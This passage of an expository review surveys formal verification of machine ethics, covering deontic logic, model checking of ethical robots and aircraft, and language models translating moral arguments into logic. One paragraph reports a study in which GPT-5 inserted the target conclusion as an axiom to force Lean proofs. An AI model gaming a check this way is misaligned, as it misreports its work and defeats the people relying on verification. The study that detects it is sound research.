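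Suppose a hospital writes two rules for R2. Delaying the drug breaks the code if the patient is in severe pain, and giving it promptly breaks the code if the hospital is short of money. If a programmer conjectured that R2 can always comply, Nitpick would return a counterexample in which the patient is in severe pain and the hospital is short of money. The programmer could then confirm by hand that both options break a rule, even if Nitpick took a long time to find the counterexample.

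The same mistake looks different in standard deontic logic, which has an axiom that obligations never conflict. If the two rules state what R2 ought to do, a prover can derive that no hospital short of money ever has a patient in severe pain. The derivation is valid because, if both conditions held, R2 ought both to delay the drug and not to delay it, which the axiom rules out. A moral code that implies something so absurd needs revision. It would be worse if the programmer did not notice and later added the facts of a case where both conditions hold. The premises would then contradict each other, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the prover could answer yes to every query. It is therefore wise to have Nitpick find a model of the premises before relying on any proof from them.

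Sometimes the fault is in the logic, not the code. Bringsjord and colleagues give a version of a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery, and it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't perform it. All four statements could easily be true in a real hospital, yet in standard deontic logic the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Rewriting the code would be the wrong response, and LogiKEy lets the user keep the code and replace the logic.

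### Every decision of an unmanned aircraft

The hospital proof assumed that the robots obey their ethical code. Model checking can test this assumption for a particular program by looking for a reachable state in which the program violates the code. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used model checking to show that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

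*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, works through an example in which an unmanned aircraft meets an intruder head-on. The aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The agent then requests other plans from a planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious concern.

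| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
| --- | --- |
| Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Low-flying rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent first compares each plan's most serious concern, so it turns left. If turning left also fails, it returns to base, because an emergency landing carries the same risk of colliding with an aircraft as returning does, plus two other risks.

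During model checking, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so any plan could succeed or fail. The model checker verified four formulas, one for each concern. Together they mean that whenever the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

Satisfying all four formulas does not quite prove that the agent chooses the best plan. A faulty agent that preferred the emergency landing to returning to base would also satisfy them, since both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. According to the paper, further formulas of the same kind could complete the proof.

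Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, describe a more general check from the 2016 work. The researchers replaced the planner with a component that produced plans with every combination of labels. The result therefore applies beyond the one intruder scenario, but the agent can still satisfy the property while making a terrible choice if the planner labels a plan wrongly or never suggests the safest one. In the conference paper, the planners were hard-coded for each scenario. The agent also had to be in one known context at a time, such as landing or taxiing, and it ignored how likely or severe a violation was.

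### The robot and the hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied Winfield's robot, which has to keep a human out of a hole. They began by rewriting its decision component in a form that their model checker could handle. The original program gave each action a weighted score. The new one first discards every action that is worse than another for humans, then discards any remaining action that is worse than another for the robot.

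They placed this program in a simulated five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle and two humans who might walk towards it. They proved that the robot always reaches its target. They could not prove that the humans never fall in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and a human, and the robot cannot reach the human without falling in itself. They did prove that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in.

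Even this result depended on a chance feature of the set-up. The robot would have had to abandon one human if both had been in danger and within reach at once, but this never happened. Its first move always took it to a far corner, and by the time both humans were in danger, the hole blocked its way to the second. A probabilistic model checker calculated that the first human never fell in and that the second did so with a probability of about 72 percent. In the physical trials with two "humans", the robot had rescued at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. Dennis and Slavkovik attribute the discrepancy largely to differences between the two environments, such as the robot's ability to reach any square in the grid in a single step.

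The strongest result came from testing the decision component alone. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in all. The model checker covered all of them and confirmed the property about humans described earlier. It also confirmed that the component chooses an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative would put the robot or a human in the hole, or a human in a collision.

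So the component is guaranteed to apply its priorities correctly to whatever predictions it receives, but those predictions may be inaccurate. The guarantee covers only the next action, so the robot could choose a harmless move that leaves it with only harmful ones. It also applies only to the rewritten program, not to the one that ran on the robot in the trials.

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues removed this last limitation in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote a physical robot's ethical rules in a language that they could translate automatically for the model checker. The rules were Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. The check covered every way two or three candidate tasks could compare under each law. It established that the robot chooses a task that violates the third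 law only if all the others violate the first or second. They accept that no proof can guarantee the right action every time in an unpredictable world, but argue that a proof can establish that the agent acts "for the right reasons".

Researchers can also check whether systems that do no ethical reasoning meet ethical requirements. *Formal Raising* (Priya and Rao, 2025) combines deontic and temporal operators to express requirements such as "consent must come before use". It uses an automated theorem prover to examine properties such as fairness and explainability in two existing systems, a loan predictor and COMPAS, which estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The prover works on formulas that describe a system, so its results hold for the real system only if the description is right.

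Learned systems like these are generally harder to verify. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between symbolic and learned systems as a compromise, because symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones usually scale better. They consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

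### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that they built the system correctly, from validation, which checks that they built the correct system. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, apply this distinction to their own work. The proof about Asimov's laws was verification because it confirmed that the robot followed the chosen order of priorities. It did not show whether that order matched the values of the people affected.

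The conference paper on aircraft contains an accidental example of the difference. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail while an aircraft carrying people is crossing the runway ahead. The text ranks a collision as the most serious concern and damage to the unmanned aircraft as the least serious, but the printed code reverses the ranks. This is probably a misprint, since the agent reportedly turned left off the runway. An agent that used the printed ranks would continue straight towards the other aircraft, and it would still pass verification as long as the formulas used the same ranks.

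Dennis and Fisher's main example is a smart home that reasons by double effect, which forbids using something bad as a means to a good end. A fire breaks out at night, and the home can turn on the lights and start an evacuation. In the model, people's safety has a value of 10, and having the lights on has a value of −1 because they use electricity. The lights let people see their way to safety, so they count as a bad means to a good end. The program therefore ruled out the plan, and the home did not start the evacuation.

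The program had applied the principle correctly, and every line of the model looked sensible, but its designers had not foreseen the result. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a system is not correct just because its stakeholders have approved its values. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights. This would also fix another fault in the printed model, which lists the lights being on as an intended result even though the principle forbids intending anything bad.

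Testing the evacuation by day would have missed the problem, because people can then see without the lights. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend verifying properties such as "if there is a fire, the home evacuates" against every combination of background facts. This approach uses verification tools for a purpose closer to validation, and it works whenever people agree on the right answer in a specific case, even if they disagree about the theory.

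*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* treats the two tasks separately. Its example is a care robot whose patient refuses to take medicine. The robot's rules set a risk level based on the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, and that level determines whether the robot accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again at once. These conditions can be partly true, so an illness can be "severe" to degree 0.9.

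For verification, the paper translates the twelve rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions, and finds no missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. For validation, it compares the rules with a reference model developed with experts and finds that they omit the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine. With this factor and a missing rule added, the model passes one of two numerical tests. In the other, the expert expected "try again later" to hold to a degree above 0.7, but the result was 0.64.

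The paper concludes that the robot's model still contains errors. However, by this stage its rules and their confidence values matched those in the reference model. The reference model would therefore fail the same test, and the experts' rules and expected answers need reconciling. Only the risk module had been implemented in software, and tools to automate the checks were still future work.

### When the principle is bad

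The main objection to verification in ethics is that a verified system can follow a bad principle perfectly. *Formal Raising* provides a probably unintentional example. It proposes using explicit ethical properties to guide an AI system's training from the start and to help select its actions. So far, the training process is only a proposal, and the work consists of a small C program and some worked examples. The program compares two actions at the highest priority on which they differ, so it prefers a lie to a truth that would endanger someone's life. The paper proves nothing about the program or any trained model.

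The program's table of properties gives protecting life the highest priority, 100, but makes non-discrimination a hard constraint. The program rejects any action that violates a hard constraint if another available action violates none. It would therefore choose a non-discriminatory action that lets a person die over a discriminatory one that saves them. Some people may defend this choice, but many would find it appalling. A proof that the program follows its table would only confirm that it always makes this choice.

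*Formal Raising* replies that formal methods cannot determine which ethics is correct, but can make a chosen ethics explicit and testable, so that people can argue about it. This seems right. Anyone who reads the table and the comparison rule together can see the problem with the hard constraint, whereas the same preference in a neural network might go unnoticed for years. But writing a principle down is not enough, as the designers of the smart home discovered. People can dispute a principle effectively only when they know what it implies in cases they care about, and provers and model checkers are good at deriving those implications. If two institutions then disagree about an action, they can trace the disagreement to a particular priority in the table.

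## Whether the formal description matches the situation

Provers and model checkers take the description of a case as given. Suppose a hospital's program has the rule that a treatment is permissible if the patient consents to it, and a nurse enters *consents(patient)*. The program correctly derives that the treatment is permissible. It would derive the same thing if the patient had nodded without understanding the question. The derivation would still be valid if a programmer replaced *consents* with *whistles* throughout, because the rules of inference depend on where a symbol occurs and not on what it means. Someone therefore has to decide whether words like *consents*, *harm* and *promise* fit the situation, since the logic cannot determine this.

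### One label in the footbridge case

In Lindner and colleagues' model, the act of pushing the man has a value of −1. Another programmer might give it 0 and leave the rest of the model unchanged, reasoning that people are right to push strangers out of the way of cars and that this push is wrong because the man dies.

| Principle | Push valued at −1 | Push valued at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontology (no intrinsically bad acts) | impermissible | permissible |
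| Utilitarianism | permissible | permissible |
| Double effect | impermissible | impermissible |

The deontological verdict reverses, and a proof assistant would accept both derivations. The other two verdicts stay the same because the utilitarian sum leaves actions out and double effect also forbids using the man's death as a means. How much a wrong label matters therefore depends on the principle. Programmers can check this easily by changing each label in turn and rerunning the solver. The results show which labels are worth arguing about, but not which value is right.

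### Missing facts and the frame problem

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argues that even a perfect ethical reasoner would misbehave if given the wrong inputs. In his thought experiment, a robot has a single moral rule, that it is unethical to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. Of the towers in the room, the red one belongs to someone who is absent, and the rest belong to the operator. The rule is so simple that any wrongdoing must come from the robot's information about the room.

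The first robot refuses an order to knock down the red tower of cans. But when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because its programmers had not included the fact that driving forward destroys any tower in the way. They could easily add this fact, but they would also need to cover cases where a red tower is hidden behind another one or a neighbouring tower topples into it.

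This is a version of the frame problem. In its original, narrow form, the problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. The fact that a lever points left after someone pulls it does not logically imply that a man who was alive before the pull is still alive. Planning formalisms handle this with the convention that every variable keeps its value unless an action or event changes it. The convention saves a great deal of writing, but it leads to false conclusions when the description omits an effect. For example, the robot could derive that the red tower will still be standing after the robot has driven forward.

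Briggs is more concerned with a wider version of the problem, which he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An agent has to work out the relevant consequences without wasting time on the rest. If programmers gave the robot every rule that might be relevant, it would have to check for a huge number of possible tricks. Briggs's example is a military robot that computes millions of ways its operators could be misusing it when it should be defending them.

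### Beliefs and intentions

The operator can also lie. Briggs's next robot accepts whatever people tell it, so when the operator says that its sensor is broken and that the red tower is really green, it knocks the tower down. An improved version relies on its own sensors when they contradict the operator. The operator then says that the former owner has given him the red tower, and the robot knocks it down again because its sensors cannot detect ownership. This lie changes only one fact in the formal description, the tower's owner, but it reverses the verdict.

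Another version stops believing the operator after any unethical order. This stops the liar from deceiving the robot, but it makes the robot useless to an honest person who has forgotten which tower is which. Briggs suggests that the robot should find out whether the operator knows the rule, realizes that the command will destroy the tower, and still wants it carried out. He points out that the robot would have to judge the operator's honesty from the operator's own answers, and he does not claim to have a solution.

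The thought experiment shows that such failures can happen even with a simple moral theory, though not how often they would happen. Applying harder principles requires even more information of this kind. Double effect, for example, requires a statement of what the agent intends, which may differ between two people who pull the same lever.

### Moral words that already need judgment

Ownership is a fairly clear concept. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, discusses less clear terms and notes that the formal semantics of a logic does not establish the link between the model and reality. The semantics assigns "the patient consents" a truth value in a model and gives rules for calculating the truth of longer sentences that contain it, but someone else has to determine whether an actual patient consents.

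The question is especially hard for thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling someone selfish, for example, both describes their behavior and criticizes them. Some philosophers, such as Simon Blackburn and R. M. Hare, think the description can be separated from the evaluation, while Hilary Putnam and Bernard Williams thought it cannot. This affects how much of the moral evaluation a program can do. If the two are separable, a programmer can write the description as an ordinary condition, such as keeping all the food, and put the criticism into the moral valuations. If they are not, whoever enters *selfish(action)* has made a moral judgment before the program derives anything.

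Even if the separation works in principle, hard cases remain. A patient who agrees to an operation because her family pressed her to has consented according to the form she signed, but perhaps not in the sense that makes consent morally important. Stenseke allows that the task is feasible in a very limited domain, such as that of a toaster that senses whether the toast is underdone, done or burnt. For that toaster, "this toast is bad" can express one of those states.

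He also considers the sceptical view that no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral words mean. If so, no program could always correctly determine whether the language's terms apply. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, the result that no general method can decide whether any given computer program has a certain kind of behaviour. The conclusion doesn't follow, because two hospitals can adopt different definitions of consent and a program can apply either one to every record it receives. Their disagreement is a reason to doubt at least one of the definitions, but it doesn't affect whether a program can apply them.

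### Letting a language model write the formulas

In most of the systems described so far, a person wrote the formulas. Researchers now often have a language model translate ordinary text into logic and leave the derivation to a solver or prover. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) describes such a system built on LogiKEy, the framework with interchangeable logics.

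In one case, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises include these facts and two principles, that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. The proposed conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment. An explanation in English is supposed to connect the premises to the conclusion. The explanation is that the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but the patient was not mentally competent, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision and the reason to treat remains.

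1. *Translation (not machine-checked).* A language model turns the premises, explanation and conclusion into formulas. No program compares their meaning with that of the sentences.
2. *Syntax and consistency (machine-checked).* The system tests whether Isabelle/HOL can read the formulas and whether the premises contradict each other.
3. *Proof (machine-checked).* Isabelle tries to derive the conclusion from the premises and the explanation.
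4. *Repair (not machine-checked).* If the proof fails, the language model receives the step that failed and rewrites the explanation to fill the gap. The system then returns to the translation step, up to three times. No program tests whether the new sentences are true.

The repair step can introduce substantial moral claims. In the fever case, GPT-4o added that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to promote wellbeing by giving life-saving treatment takes precedence. Many doctors would agree with this moral principle, but it settles the case, and GPT-4o added it because the proof was incomplete without it. The argument also depends on the label "not autonomous". If the patient had refused the same treatment in writing while well, the label and the conclusion would both be doubtful, although the proof would still be valid.

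Farjami and colleagues tested the system on 103 arguments, 47 of them from bioethics, with two language models and four logics. A success is a case in which the prover accepts the explanation, if necessary after repairs. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Logic | Successes | Syntax errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-order logic | 39.8% | 2.9% |
| Standard deontic logic | 77.7% | 1.9% |
| Åqvist's conditional deontic logic | 51.5% | 12.6% |
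| Carmo and Jones's deontic logic | 74.8% | 5.8% |

The choice of logic clearly affects whether a proof goes through. The table is much weaker evidence about whether the translations are accurate. A parser can catch syntax errors, but a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning counts towards a success if the proof works. The system is also given the conclusion in advance and may revise the explanation until it reaches that conclusion. Farjami and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they make no moral claim about how the cases should come out. The success rate therefore measures how often the system can complete an argument, and the system could presumably complete some arguments for the opposite conclusion too.

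A translation can look reasonable and still lose content. With standard deontic logic, the language model used a single unanalysed symbol for the claim that one fact is a reason for an action. The formula therefore did not link the reason to the obligation it was supposed to support, and the model had to write new sentences to restore the link. In the fever case, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to an explanation that the prover accepted.

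*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested directly for unfaithful translations, though not in ethics. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate 303 reasoning problems from English into the proof assistant Lean and prove or refute each problem's conclusion. When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, they usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof. When the researchers instead fixed the translation before asking for a proof, GPT-5 added extra axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the added axiom was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove.

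A program can detect an added axiom by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 rarely added axioms, but it made errors in the translation itself, and the comparison cannot detect those. In one problem, it translated a design *by* Max as a design that Max adores. The language model that Kim and colleagues used to check translations missed this error.

### What consistency establishes

A set of formulas is consistent if they can all be true together, which solvers are good at testing. A contradiction shows that at least one formula is false or mistranslated, but consistency is not evidence that a description is right, because consistent formulas may all be wrong. For example, both values for the push in the footbridge case are consistent with the rest of the model.

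Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, used logic to look for contradictions in the moral advice of language models. They wrote 36 prompts, with three wordings for each combination of four scenarios and three ethical theories (deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). Three fairly small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) answered them. Gemini agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, and the researchers compared pairs of answers to different wordings of the same question. The highest contradiction rate they report, 78 percent, comes from one scenario under deontology, in which 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Adding up their results for all 108 pairs gives 19 conflicts, or about 18 percent.

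Some of these conflicts may come from the translation. In the scenario with the highest rate, someone lies to a mother with dementia about her dead husband. Llama concluded one answer by saying that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another answer, it depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect her from harm. Write *M* for "the choice is morally correct", *B* for "motivations and consequences form the basis of the decision" and *W* for the weighing, including long-term consequences. The translations are

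*M* ↔ *B* and *M* ↔ ○*W*.

Nokhiz and colleagues infer that *B* ↔ ○*W* and treat this as an inconsistency, because *B* describes a fact and ○*W* states an obligation. But *B* and ○*W* can both be true, so a solver would find no contradiction. The formulas are also poor translations. "Depends on" does not mean "if and only if": a picnic may depend on the weather, but it doesn't happen if and only if there is weather. One prompt asked whether lying was morally correct and the other asked about telling the truth, yet *M* stands for both.

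Another example concerns a library with limited funds. Llama's answer used "morally justifiable" to describe giving resources to small branches, and later "morally correct". The translators made this an obligation, which conflicts with another answer, in which favouring the busy branches could also be justifiable. If they had written "permissible", there would have been no conflict. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation may lose nuance when an answer is ambiguous or hedged, and nearly all the answers they print are hedged. The models may well be inconsistent, but we cannot tell from the study how often until someone separates the models' contradictions from those the translators introduced.

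De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, did use a solver, and they wanted it to find a conflict. A language model extracted moral dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and encoded each as a premise *P* and two duties, *D*₁ and *D*₂. The solver Z3 then tested three conditions:

- *P* and *D*₁ can be true together;
- *P* and *D*₂ can be true together;
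- *P*, *D*₁ and *D*₂ cannot all be true together.

Of 185 candidates, 156 passed the test. In a separate batch of 130 invented dilemmas, the test rejected 20 because the agent could fulfil both duties and 9 because the encoding was defective. The defect was usually that the premise already ruled out one of the duties.

The Z3 check cannot detect when a conflict exists only in the encoding. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean is a mayor on whom a town depends when he learns that a court may condemn another man in his place. One could encode his duties as *reveal* and *not reveal*, and the pair would pass all three tests. The same pair would pass even if the novel offered him a compromise, such as finding someone to run the town's factory before he confessed. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the encoding and not the story. They add that the encoding cannot express that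 one duty outweighs the other, which is often what a dilemma is about.

They then trained a small language model to argue about the 156 dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judged to be better. Consistency here means giving the same verdict when the options are reversed. On ambiguous cases from another dataset, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. However, the model's accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable also fell, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent, and it accepted the user's framing of a problem more often. The researchers trained each of the three versions only once, but all three showed the same pattern. The result is relevant to logic-based methods because they achieve this kind of consistency almost automatically. A solver should return the same verdict when the same formulas are reordered, even if they misdescribe the case.

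### Whether people can inspect the translation

Checking a formula against a situation requires understanding both the notation and the situation. This weakens an argument that defenders of logic-based methods can make, that anyone can read formulas, unlike the weights of a neural network. A logician can see that a formula uses "obligatory" where the text has "justifiable", but probably can't tell whether a feverish patient is competent. A nurse is more likely to be able to judge the patient's competence but less likely to be able to read the formula.

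Training in logic is not a complete safeguard either. *STL* (2023) concludes from experiments with people that temporal logic specifications are not inherently interpretable, and that formal methods experts overestimate how interpretable they are. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examined misconceptions about temporal logic over several years, including among people with formal training. If users misunderstand a property they have written, the tool will still apply it as written.

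The best figures on how well people judge translations come from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), a system based on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 percent of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7 percent also passed a check of their meaning by two language models. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors made up 23.8 points of this 29.5-point difference. In an audit of another system's translations, each pair of the three reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 percent of cases. So even qualified people looking for errors will disagree about a fair number of translations.

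Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the judge rejected 54 of the models' translations, but a further review by language models found that only 4 of these were translation errors. Some of this progress, such as better handling of "if" and "only if", should carry over to ethics. But mathematical terms have agreed definitions, many of them already in Lean's library, and there is no such library for "harm" or "consent". *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that a sentence in ordinary language is sometimes too ambiguous to correspond to any single formal concept. Even a better translator would then have to choose one reading or ask which was meant.

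People may catch mistranslations more easily if they can check English instead of logic. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes translating a sentence into logic, translating the formula back into English, and then formalizing that English. If the two formulas are not equivalent, at least one step went wrong. The automatic comparison would miss the mistake in the library example, since "morally correct" would become "obligatory", which would then produce the same formula again. But a librarian who saw the English version next to the original answer could notice the change without knowing any logic. None of these studies measured how often people would catch a mistranslated moral premise this way, and people would still have to judge whether a correctly translated sentence was true.

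## Whether one formalism can serve rival ethical theories

A neutral formalism can express both sides when people agree on every fact of a case but disagree about what to do. For example, two doctors might accept the same formal description of the feverish patient who refuses treatment, but one might put autonomy first and the other wellbeing.

A formalism that is neutral between ethical theories allows a fair comparison of them. If a utilitarian and a deontologist each write their own model of the footbridge case, their verdicts may differ because their models differ. When both apply their principles to the same model, any difference in their verdicts must come from the principles. Neutrality would also let a hospital change its moral principle without rewriting its description of the ward.

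It is easier for a formalism to reproduce the verdicts of rival theories than to be faithful to their reasons.

### Six principles in one planning language

Lindner and colleagues define six moral principles over the same planning tasks. Let a plan π consist of the actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ and end in the state *s*ₙ. As before, u gives the value of a fact, an action or a whole state. A harm is a fact with a negative value.

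| Principle | A plan π is permissible if and only if | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | it contains no intrinsically bad action | u(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every *i* |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state is better than its final state | u(*s*ₙ) ≥ u(*s*′) for every reachable *s*′ |
| Do no harm | every harm in its final state would remain if the agent skipped any of its actions | for every harm *h* in *s*ₙ and every π′ made by skipping actions of π, *h* holds at the end of π′ |
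| Asimovian | no other plan avoids any harm in its final state | for every harm *h* in *s*ₙ and every plan π′, *h* holds at the end of π′ |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in its final state is a means to a goal | for every harm *h* in *s*ₙ and every goal fact *g*, *h* is not a means to *g* |
| Double effect | it meets the five conditions below | conditions 1 to 5 |

A harm *h* is a means to a goal fact *g* if *g* holds in *s*ₙ but would fail if one deleted *h* from the effects of some of the plan's actions. The five conditions for double effect are:

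1. The plan satisfies the deontological principle.
2. At least one goal fact is good: u(*g*) > 0 for some *g*.
3. No goal fact is bad: u(*g*) < 0 for no *g*.
4. The plan satisfies the do-no-instrumental-harm principle.
5. The final state is good on balance: u(*s*ₙ) > 0.

Applied to the two trolley cases, the definitions give twelve verdicts.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | What decides it |
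| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | permissible | impermissible | Pulling has a value of 0, pushing −1 |
| Utilitarian | permissible | permissible | Acting leads to a sum of 4, refraining to −4 |
| Do no harm | impermissible | impermissible | Without the act, the one man would live |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | Another plan would have spared the one man |
| Do no instrumental harm | permissible | impermissible | Only on the footbridge does the rescue depend on his death |
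| Double effect | permissible | impermissible | The push fails conditions 1 and 4 |

The six principles produce only three patterns of verdicts on these two cases, so the cases do not distinguish all six. The deontological principle and do-no-instrumental-harm agree on both cases but would disagree about a harmless lie. If the modeller labels lying as bad, the deontological principle forbids the lie, while do-no-instrumental-harm permits it because it causes no harm.

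The Asimovian principle is named after Asimov's first law, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. It forbids pulling the lever because the one death was avoidable, and refraining because the five deaths were avoidable. Neither the bystander nor the person on the footbridge therefore has a permissible option. Do-no-harm permits refraining in both cases because it compares a plan only with versions of that plan that omit some of its actions, and an empty plan has no actions to omit.

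Double effect has a similar problem in the footbridge case. Doing nothing leads to a sum of −4, which fails the fifth condition, so the definition permits neither pushing nor refraining. If the principle is restricted to plans that reach the goal, it doesn't cover doing nothing, which does not save the five. The program then gives no verdict on refraining, even though most defenders of double effect would recommend it.

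### When a harm counts as a means

The definition of a means refers to "some of the plan's actions" because identifying a means can require deleting one action or several. If a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that people can see an object, they can still see it when only one source of light is deleted, so one has to delete both to discover that light was the means. If the robot presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, so one has to delete only one. Lindner and colleagues therefore try every combination of actions.

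Whether the push is permitted also depends on how the modeller divides the facts into variables. The model combines the man's death and his presence on the track into one fact, so deleting that fact removes his body too, and the trolley reaches the five. If another modeller used separate variables for where the man is and whether he is alive, deleting his death would leave a living man on the track, who would also stop the trolley. His death would no longer be a means, so the do-no-instrumental-harm principle would permit the push. If the modeller also gave pushing a value of 0, double effect would permit it too. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the formalism leaves the modeller to resolve it when choosing the variables.

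A more serious gap is that the definition, read literally, deletes effects only from the agent's own actions and never from events. Suppose the main track is empty, and a man pulls the lever so that the trolley kills his rich uncle on the sidetrack. His goal is the inheritance (+2), which passes to him automatically once the uncle is dead (−1). The death is an effect of the trolley's advance, so there is nothing to delete from the pull, and the death does not count as a means. The final sum is 1, so double effect permits the murder. Deleting the effect from events as well would fix this case without changing the verdict on the original pull.

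Because all six principles share one language, researchers can prove how they are related. Lindner and colleagues prove that do-no-harm permits every plan the Asimovian principle permits. But do-no-harm can permit plans that do-no-instrumental-harm forbids, such as one that makes use of a harm that would have happened anyway. Do-no-harm permits this plan because skipping the action would not prevent the harm, while do-no-instrumental-harm forbids it because the goal depends on the harm.

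### Double effect with intention and belief

In the planning version, an agent's intentions are simply its goal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, represent intentions separately, using a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action passes their test if:

1. the program cannot derive that the action is forbidden;
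2. the net value of its effects, up to a chosen time, exceeds a threshold γ;
3. the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one;
4. no bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also describe a condition requiring that the agent would rather not have to act, but leave it out because it is hard to automate.

In their scenario, a trolley threatens two people, and a third person is either on the sidetrack or close enough for the agent to push. Each death has a value of −1, everything else has a value of 0, and γ is 0.5. The programmer supplies the premise that the agent ought to save the two. The agent knows its situation and believes it has this obligation, so the logic implies that it intends to save them. Switching the trolley to the sidetrack meets all four conditions, while pushing the third person fails only the fourth. In the planning model, pushing also failed the first condition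 because the modellers had labelled it as bad.

The two versions also count value differently. The planning version permits switching only because it scores survival as well as death. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord score only deaths, but they count what the action changes. Switching adds one death (−1) and prevents two (+2), a net gain of 1, which is above the threshold.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also use a different test for whether a bad effect is a means. Their program removes every statement about the people and things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the push case, nobody can block the trolley once the third person is removed, so his death was a means. In the switch case, the two survive without him, so his death was not a means. This test avoids the problem of closeness, since removing the man removes both his body and his death. But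 it works badly when the good and bad effects involve the same person, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord partly acknowledge. Suppose a drug makes a patient nauseous and later cures her. With every statement about the patient removed, the program can't derive the cure, so the nausea counts as a means and double effect forbids the drug. The planning version gives the right answer here because it deletes only the nausea.

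Representing intention separately matters less than representing belief. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Double effect permits the first car's action and forbids the second's, although both actions have the same utility. A planner could represent the second car's intention by including the dog's death in its goal, which would violate the third condition of the planning version. But the planning version cannot represent false beliefs, and Pablo, the prisoner in Sartre's story, falsely believed that his comrade was not in the cemetery.

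A formalism that offered only the doctrine of double effect would not be neutral between ethical theories, because utilitarians reject the doctrine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that it is in a sense neutral, and cite a study in which people's choices in trolley cases fitted it whatever their ethical persuasion. But people who agree about a few cases can still disagree about the principle.

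### Deontic logic and consequences

Standard deontic logic can accommodate consequentialist theories because it leaves open what makes an alternative to the present situation ideal, which could be obedience to a law or the greatest total wellbeing. Dyoub and colleagues' doubt about using deontic logic for these theories is understandable, since "it ought to be that" doesn't refer to results.

Horty fills this gap with values. In *Agency and Obligation* (1996) he takes the idea of dominance from decision theory, and his book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) develops it into a form of act utilitarianism. Let *K* and *L* be two choices open to an agent, and let *S* be any combination of choices by everyone else. Then *L* is at least as good as *K* if

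v(*h*) ≤ v(*h*′) for every *S*, every outcome *h* of *K* given *S*, and every outcome *h*′ of *L* given *S*.

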